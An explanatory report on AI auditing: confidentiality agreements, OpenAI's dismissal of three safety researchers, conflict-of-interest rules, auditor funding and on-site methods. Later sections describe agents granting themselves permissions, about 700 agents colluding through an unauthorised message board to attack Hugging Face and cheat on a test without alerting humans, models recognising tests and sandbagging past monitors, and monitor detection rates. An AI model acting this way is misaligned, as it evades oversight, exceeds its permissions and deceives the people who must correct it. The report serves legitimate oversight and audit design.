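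### How financial auditors keep secrets

Financial auditors see payrolls, unannounced mergers and customers' debts without renegotiating the basic rules of confidentiality for each client. In the United States, the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids accountants to disclose a client's confidential information without specific consent. Under the code, this duty does not override a valid subpoena, the law, a review of the accountant's work by other accountants, or an ethics investigation. An accountant who leaks confidential information can be held liable in court and lose their licence.

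AI auditors have no comparable licence, so their contracts must set out most of these rules. The contracts could copy the accountants' exceptions almost word for word. The exception for review by other accountants would be particularly useful, because it would let experts from another auditing body check whether a team had missed something. The rules on records are also a good model. Auditors of American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, while an AI developer may want its auditor's notes deleted within days.

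AI auditors need a right to publish their findings that financial auditors mostly do without. A company publishes its own accounts, and its auditor adds an opinion that usually reveals little about the evidence. An AI auditor often has to describe internal systems that the developer has never made public. If the agreement forbade all disclosure without consent, the developer could decide whether readers learned of a fault. Financial auditors of public companies may also have to report illegal acts to the SEC if the company fails to deal with them, whatever their contract says.

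### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor's NDA does not protect the developer's employees, who have signed their own confidentiality agreements. An engineer could break theirs by telling an auditor something the auditor is entitled to hear.

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. The first press reports said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a 1 October summary, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it.

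OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or the break-in, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

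Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in their 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was developing its policies while the work went on. They said Korbak had made every effort to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

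Their accounts of what OpenAI told them also differ from one another. Korbak said the company cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he replied that he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang's case apparently did not involve auditors. OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. METR declined to comment on the firings.

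On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved, but its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the suspicion was that model designs had been leaked.

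METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names Greenblatt as a Redwood Research employee who worked for METR at OpenAI's premises during the investigation. Some of the chats may have been part of the audit, and others may have concerned something else or taken place at another time, but outsiders can't tell without the messages or the dates. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

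The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an employee can discuss a permitted subject with a permitted person and still break a rule about which app to use. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to dislike disappearing messages, because it cannot check what its staff have shared in them. But it has not published enough to show that anyone leaked a secret. Dismissing an auditor's main contact without written reasons will also make other employees cautious, whether or not the decision was fair.

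Whistleblower law would probably have done little to protect employees in conversations of this kind. Safety researchers may well count as protected employees under SB 53, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so the act does not protect telling METR about a danger. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover such disclosures either. An employee who talks to an auditor therefore depends almost entirely on the employer's permission.

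The developer should put that permission in writing before an audit begins. It could authorise staff to answer auditors' questions on any subject within scope, and promise not to punish honest mistakes about where the scope ends. The developer could also provide a messaging channel that stores messages and lets only security staff investigating a suspected leak read them. Employees would then know which app to use, and the developer could investigate a leak without asking for anyone's phone. For anything outside the scope, employees would ask a named person, who would have to answer within a day or so. The fired researchers urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

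### How well the threat of a lawsuit works

To enforce an NDA, the developer first has to work out who talked. The Information, a technology news site, published a story on 1 September about supposed changes that made an OpenAI model harder to monitor. The three researchers denied being the source and said they did not know who was. Many people may know the same fact, and one of them can pass it on without copying a file. A developer could give each auditor a slightly different version of a document so that it could trace a leaked copy, but this would not identify an auditor who repeated something from memory.

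Even a successful lawsuit can't make leaked information secret again. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that restricted sharing. About a week later, someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others continued to circulate. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court rejected an order against publishing a program for unlocking DVDs, partly because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A court order is most useful before publication, when a developer can show that a particular secret is about to be disclosed.

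Large damages are also a weaker deterrent than they appear, because nobody can pay more than they have. Let p be the chance that a developer identifies the culprit and wins, D the damages and A everything the auditor owns. The auditor's expected payment is then

p × min(D, A),

where min(D, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a small non-profit has $10 million, a leaked training method is worth $500 million, and the developer has a 10 percent chance of winning. The expected payment is 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million. Doubling the damages to $1 billion would not change it, whereas raising the chance of winning to 50 percent would increase it to $5 million. Good access records should therefore deter leaks better than a larger penalty does. The calculation leaves out legal costs and the loss of future work, which may worry an auditing body more than damages. It also shows why unlimited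 liability is a poor bargain, since it adds nothing to the expected payment but leaves an honest auditor facing ruin if a court gets the facts wrong.

The threat may be most effective against people who have done nothing wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter in 2024 stating that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. The signatories gave few details, which could mean that the agreements were holding them back or that they had little to reveal.

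Former OpenAI employees who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, or who later criticised the company, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and in May 2024 it released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it. Until then, people had to decide whether to test a threat that the company had apparently never carried out. Auditors with a vague NDA face a similar choice, and defending against even a weak lawsuit can cost a small organisation more than it earned from the audit. A clear list of protected secrets lets auditors check each sentence before they publish it.

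## Setting the conflict-of-interest rules

A lawsuit usually comes too late to protect a leaked secret, so it helps to remove auditors' motives for leaking. Conflict-of-interest rules do this by restricting auditors' ties to the developer's rivals. They are also meant to keep auditors' judgement independent of the developer.

Protecting a company's secrets and keeping its auditor impartial often require different rules. Suppose an auditor finishes four months at OpenAI and takes a job at Google DeepMind. The auditor may bring knowledge of OpenAI's training methods, but had no special reason to be kind to OpenAI. A ban on joining rivals would address this problem, but the auditor could still join OpenAI. No secret would leave the company in that case, but readers might wonder whether the auditor softened the report in the hope of an offer. Addressing that concern would take a separate ban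 on joining the audited company.

A developer that drafts the rules will put protecting its secrets first. It may even benefit from leaving the second gap open, because auditors who hope to work for it have a reason to please it.

### Rules for accountants, bank examiners and platform auditors

Older professions have written conflict-of-interest rules mostly to protect judgement. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose Title II restricts the auditors of public companies. The table lists Title II's main rules alongside those for US bank examiners and for auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in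 the EU.

| Law | Rule | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 201 | The auditor may not also keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or internal audits, manage or recruit for it, act as its broker or investment adviser, or give it legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The accounting regulator can add to the list. | While the firm is the auditor |
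| Section 202 | The client's audit committee, a part of its board, must approve all audit work and other permitted services beforehand, with an exception for small amounts. | Each service |
| Section 203 | The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others. | After five consecutive years |
| Section 204 | The auditor must tell the audit committee about critical accounting policies and alternatives discussed with management. | Each audit |
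| Section 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, finance chief or chief accountant took part in that company's audit while working for the firm. | One year before the audit begins |
| US bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k) | A senior examiner with broad, continuing responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not take paid work from that bank or its parent company. | One year after leaving the agency |
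| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The auditor may not provide the platform with other services related to the subject of the audit. | 12 months before and 12 months after |
| Article 37 | The same organisation may not keep auditing a platform indefinitely. | At most ten consecutive years |
| Article 37 | The fee may not depend on the result. | Each audit |

None of these rules stops anyone from joining a rival of the audited company. Accounting firms often audit competing companies and rely on professional confidentiality to protect each client. An AI developer that copied these rules would therefore need to add protection for its secrets.

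The two one-year limits apply to different parties. Section 206 lets the accountant take the job, but a company that hires its auditor as finance chief can't use that audit firm for a time. The rule for bank examiners applies to the individual, and an examiner who breaks it can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from banking for up to five years. Congress passed it in 2004, after a Senate investigation found that the lead examiner of Riggs Bank had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls against money laundering and later gone to work there.

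The bank rule is the better model for AI audits. An AI auditor is more likely to get an offer for a safety research job than for chief executive, so a ban limited to top jobs would miss most cases.

### Equity and donors

An auditor who owns shares in the developer loses money if an unfavorable report lowers the share price, so the usual remedy is to ban such holdings. Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. A stake in a rival is also a conflict of interest, because an auditor with OpenAI shares could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic.

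Under Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the organisation owns no equity in any AI developer. At a minimum, it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they, or a spouse, partner or dependent, have a significant financial interest. The policy distinguishes direct equity from shares held through a diversified fund. This is sensible because pension funds own shares in Google and Microsoft, so a ban on every indirect holding would exclude almost anyone with a pension.

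Donors can also have a stake. In 2025 Transluce received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. The donors have no say over any report, but they could stop giving. Transluce is assessing OpenAI, so it received more money from employees of the company's main rival than from the company's own employees. Transluce promises to disclose such funding alongside its findings so that readers can take it into account. But it counts only people employed by a developer when they gave the money, so a donor who had left Anthropic a month earlier with millions of dollars in shares would not appear in the figure.

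### Fees and free compute

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment from OpenAI for their pilot. Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations if both it and the developer disclose the payment, but it had not done any by November 2026.

Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, to embed evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could easily afford to lose that, but the managers and staff who run the project might be less willing to lose it. A non-profit the size of METR would come to depend on even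 a small fraction of that sum.

Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic look like a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. The SEC generally bars an accounting firm from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except to provide professional services or buy the company's products as an ordinary customer.

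Auditors who refuse cash often accept free use of the models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Developers charge customers by the token, so these have a market price. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that refusing cash does not make an organisation independent if it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. US bank examiners face a stricter rule, since it is a crime for a bank to give its examiner a gift.

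An auditor can't test a closed model without running it, and the AI analysis for the Hugging Face investigation alone cost about $400,000. If auditors had to pay for this themselves, only rich organisations could do the work. It is better to treat compute for the audit as an expense the developer should pay, and free tokens for the auditor's other research as a gift. The developer could put audit tokens in a separate account that closes when the audit ends, and the auditor could publish their value at list price. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose free compute in the research that uses that compute, but not to state its value.

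### Other contracts

An auditor who does other work for a developer may have to judge that work. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from auditing books it has kept, and the 12-month rule in the Digital Services Act serves a similar purpose. A company that helped build an AI developer's monitoring system should not assess whether that system works.

An auditor's contract with a developer's rival threatens both the developer's secrets and the auditor's judgement. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman uses the case to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which forbids the company under evaluation to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. The standard does require the evaluator to disclose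 a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority investor without a board seat or information rights might learn nothing about OpenAI, but OpenAI should find out what rights Anthropic's investment carries before handing over its checkpoints.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Over two years, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the others under the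 old one. They made four changes:

1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers went back to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59 percent exceeded it when the measurements were repeated. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time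 reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

A made-up example shows why paying auditors from a pool and assigning them at random might have this effect. Suppose an AI developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and a critical report would lower the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 percent. An honest critical report would then cost the auditor 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000, in expected income for the next year alone. If the fee comes from a pool and someone other than the developer assigns the work without regard to past findings, the expected loss is zero.

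The central pool would probably be the easiest part to copy, because it works even with few auditors. Developers could contribute in proportion to revenue, and independent trustees could pay for the audits from it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

Random assignment would be much harder for AI audits. Measuring smoke is a routine skill, whereas OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, and a group that studies the inside of models can't easily replace one that tests monitoring. If one qualified auditor is busy and another has a conflict, there may be nobody left to choose from. Random assignment would also move the same people between developers, which may be good for their judgement but would give them several rivals' secrets. An independent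 body that picked the most suitable auditor without a conflict would keep some of the benefit of random assignment, as long as the developer could not influence its choice.

A second team could repeat some parts of an AI audit, such as planting another alert in a monitor or regrading a sample of transcripts, but not a frank interview. Bringing in a second team would also expose the developer's secrets to more people.

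The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because most were introduced together. It also took place under a law that required the plants to submit audits, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary pool could leave after a bad report. And a pool addresses only financial conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that an auditor who wants access for future evaluations has a reason to please the developer, and this is just as true of an auditor who works for free.

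### Jobs before and after an audit

A former employee may go easy on old colleagues or, after a bad departure, be too hard on them. Someone who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to avoid annoying it. One item on AEF-1's checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that someone who left such a job last month, or has an offer to start one next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

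Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One person on METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR included this in its own list of disclosures, although the question about simultaneous employment did not require it. Another researcher, who had left OpenAI for METR, was credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. The third had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, was listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on how GPT-4o and other models handle mental health.

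These examples show gaps in the checklist, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding. The job talks are the most worrying because the person had something to gain during the work. US federal officials generally have to stay out of any matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. An auditor in that position could stop working on the audit until the talks end. If nobody else on the team can replace the person's expertise, a colleague without such ties should check their conclusions, and the report should explain what happened.

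A **cooling-off period** extends these limits to the time before and after an audit. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessments. The effect of these periods depends on whether they cover jobs at OpenAI, its rivals or both. Transluce's policy bars people who currently work for a developer from evaluating it but sets no cooling-off period.

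One year is a common waiting period before an auditor can work for a company they audited. An auditor who expects to quadruple their salary can probably wait that long, so the delay does not remove the temptation to trade a favorable report for a job. But it makes such a trade harder to arrange, and it gives other people time to notice what the auditor missed. The delay may protect secrets better than it prevents biased reports, because much of what an auditor knows about training methods will be out of date after a year.

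Secrecy is the harder half to enforce in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based. State law voids nearly all contracts that keep people from working in their profession. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court voided an agreement that would have kept an accountant from serving certain former clients for 18 months. A clause that bars an auditor from joining Google DeepMind after an audit of OpenAI would probably fail for the same reason. Rivals also can't easily promise one another not to hire recent auditors. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other companies over agreements not to recruit one another's staff.

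A developer could much more easily promise not to hire its own auditors for a year, especially if the promise covered only people who had worked on its audit. That would protect the auditors' judgement without binding them or involving any rival. To keep auditors out of rival companies, lawmakers would probably have to write a cooling-off period into statute, as Congress did for bank examiners.

### Friends, partners and shared offices

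The AI safety field is small, and many of its members know one another well. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some employees of AI developers (both statements are quoted by Gyges). *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

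Financial regulators punish auditors for personal ties to clients. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two SEC cases. One of its partners had become close friends with a client's finance chief, and another had been in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. AI is too small a field to ban every friendship, but a reasonable rule would keep people from auditing the work of a romantic partner, close relative, housemate or close friend. The rule should also cover the managers who decide the auditors' pay and promotion, because a junior auditor may hesitate to criticise the work of a manager's spouse.

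Staff who share an office can overhear secrets more easily, and they also find it harder to criticise people they meet every day. METR's confidentiality levels help protect secrets but do little to keep judgement impartial. They may even make bias worse, because at the strictest level few colleagues can notice when a researcher is going easy on a friend. At least one reviewer without ties to the developer should therefore have access to the evidence.

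OpenAI's right to approve staff for Transluce's pilot raises a similar problem. OpenAI has good reason to ask whether an auditor is about to join a rival, but much less reason to reject one for being too friendly with OpenAI. The developer should therefore check for threats to its secrets, and someone it does not control should check the auditor's ties to the developer.

### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

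In September 2026 Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges replied within days that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The most serious objection was to METR's social ties. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that the independence of the accountant's managers would matter too.

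Gyges also traces METR's funding back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The funder supported the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that METR split from. METR later received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had also funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

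The final objections are that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

Bak-Coleman (2026) broadens the argument about money in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of oil companies with similar ties. METR's conflict policy has a similar test, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The test is good, but someone other than METR has to decide whether METR passes it.

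The chain of grants is weak evidence of bias towards Anthropic, because many of the donors gave out of fear of what AI companies might do. Other critics object to METR's links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. Those links might make an evaluator too alarmed instead of too lenient. The personal ties are harder to dismiss, and METR has disclosed them itself. METR is less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests.

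The best reply is that an outsider with no ties to the field might miss the problems that matter. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models. METR's first audit at Anthropic supports this, since it uncovered a monitoring flaw that people unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure would probably have overlooked. METR has also published material that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its introduction that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This counts against the idea that METR is simply protecting its friends, though a critical report can still be milder than the facts warrant.

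The number of auditors that stricter rules exclude depends heavily on how they define a conflict. Suppose 120 people could do this work, and 60 of them have worked for one of four leading developers in the past four years, 15 at each. If people are barred only from auditing their own recent employer, 105 remain for an audit of any of the four. If those 60 people are barred from auditing all four developers, only 60 others remain, and excluding everyone with friends in the industry might leave almost nobody. The first rule removes the most obvious conflicts and excludes only 15 people from each audit.

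People with weaker ties can still help with an audit without deciding its result. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, an expert with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects, as Bak-Coleman notes. An AI auditing team could likewise let a former Anthropic engineer explain how the training records work, while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions. METR has only about 35 employees, so it may not have enough people without ties for every audit and could borrow reviewers from universities or other evaluators.

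Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would be cheap compared with the audits, and METR would no longer be the judge of its own independence. The reviewer could name the people who should stay away from Anthropic, and METR could replace them and keep everyone else's expertise.

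## Carrying out the audit on site

Auditors can combine tests, documents (including logs and transcripts) and interviews, because each can fill gaps left by the others. A test shows how a system behaves now, under conditions the auditor chose, but not how it behaved last quarter. Documents can cover earlier periods, but they contain only what a person or program recorded. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, but they forget, and they may not be impartial if they are describing their own work.

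### One claim followed through all three

The third claim that Apollo Research wants developers to be able to make is that the model never attempted subversion during internal use. A developer might support this claim by pointing out that its monitors raised no alert about attempted subversion all quarter. The figures that follow are invented.

The auditor starts with documents. Billing records for computing power list 2 million jobs in which the model worked as an agent, but the monitoring system recorded only 1.9 million. The developer's evidence therefore covers at most 95 percent of these jobs, which the auditor can learn only by comparing the two sets of records.

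The auditor then asks engineers about the missing 100,000 jobs. One says a research team uses a separate cluster that the monitors have never covered. Another remembers an agent that gave itself extra permissions in May. The team reversed the change and filed no report, because nothing had broken. The auditor goes back to the permission logs and finds the change. This shows that the claim is false, unless the developer defines "subversion" narrowly enough to exclude what the agent did.

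For the other 1.9 million jobs, the lack of alerts means little unless the monitors work. The auditor plants 200 transcripts of made-up attempts, and the monitors flag 160, or 80 percent. If the model had made n real attempts, each with the same 20 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance of seeing no alert at all would be

0.2ⁿ.

For two attempts, the chance that both go unnoticed is 4 percent, so detecting none would be good evidence of one attempt at most. But a capable model's real attempts might be much harder to spot than the planted ones. If the monitors caught only 10 percent of them, the chance of missing all n attempts would be 0.9ⁿ, and even 28 attempts would all go unnoticed about 5 percent of the time. Both calculations also treat the attempts as independent, although a model that has got past a monitor once may well do it the same way again. The result depends heavily on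 how realistic the planted attempts are. Interviews help here too, because engineers know what earlier misbehaviour looked like.

Reading 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would be a poor substitute for this test. If none of them showed an attempt, that would only suggest a rate below about one in 1,000, as in the earlier example of flattery. There could still be up to 1,900 attempts in 1.9 million jobs.

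Auditors can use the three kinds of evidence to check one another only if they come from different sources. An engineer who has read the incident report may repeat its mistakes. In the investigation at OpenAI, AI-run searches of the transcripts found that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. Both views probably relied on much of the same written reasoning, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The attack's end date is better supported. OpenAI gave it as 13 July, Hugging Face separately reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts are consistent with that date.

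The evidence sometimes still conflicts when the visit ends. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of company staff.

### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

An Anthropic employee initiated the first embedded assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It was separate from the wider risk assessment METR was then carrying out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a subset of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and found some the company had not known about. METR published an account on 26 March and added further findings to the risk report in May.

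The evidence came mainly from direct tests. Charnock and colleagues note that the risk report's account mentions no assessment of what happens after a monitor raises an alert, such as whether someone reviews it in time. The exercise is therefore better evidence of whether Anthropic would detect misbehaviour than of whether it would stop it.

One person working for three weeks can find faults, but that work would have been weak grounds for declaring the monitoring sound, especially since no colleague was on site to challenge the choice of tests.

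### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied far more on records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening.

Under the agreement, the investigators were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigators therefore could not judge whether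 OpenAI should have prevented the behaviour.

They had two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and the other was a set of transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The evidence grew with each visit, as METR described in the report:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of the relevant agent activity in the transcripts |
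|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | About 150,000 at first, 1.2 million by the end | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30 percent, as OpenAI later calculated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90 percent |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task, but this rarely held them back. The searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident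 Technical Report*, the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

The investigators could not test the main model directly. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it kept the investigators from rerunning the task with different instructions to see whether the agents would still have cheated. They concluded from the transcripts that the test had contributed to the cheating, because many of its tasks were impossible and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. This explanation is plausible, but rerunning the task could have tested it.

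### White-box methods in practice

Neither audit appears to have examined a model's weights or activations. The one at Anthropic tested monitoring software. At OpenAI, the investigators read messages and transcripts, and used GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface as a research assistant. They had unusually good outside-the-box access, but an auditor can work on site for weeks and still have less white-box access than outside researchers have to an open model.

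Written reasoning partly makes up for this. METR found that monitors caught an average of 80 percent of misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning and 52 percent when they could not, according to Charnock and colleagues. But written reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 did and, when told to, can deliberately do badly on a test without alerting monitors built to catch this. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that earns rewards.

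Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra over three days and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra remarked in 41 to 51 percent of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had already argued that outside evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise tests.

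The white-box method that needs the least computation is a **linear probe**, a simple classifier that an auditor trains on activations to recognise, say, deception. It works on very large models and adds little computation. Apollo researchers tested probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With the probe set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies in their tests, but they judged it not good enough to serve as a robust defence. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 replies the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be right. It could give an auditor a shorter list of replies to read, but an alert alone would prove very little. In its *February 2026 progress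 report*, METR was still exploring probes as a way to detect models reasoning about being tested.

**Steering** changes the activations while the model runs. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used it to suppress internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. This is probably the most useful white-box experiment for an audit at present, because it addresses the doubt Apollo had about Astra. But steering can disturb other parts of the model's thinking, so bad behaviour under steering may not be what the model would do outside a test. An auditor should compare the effects of steering with those of random changes of the same size.

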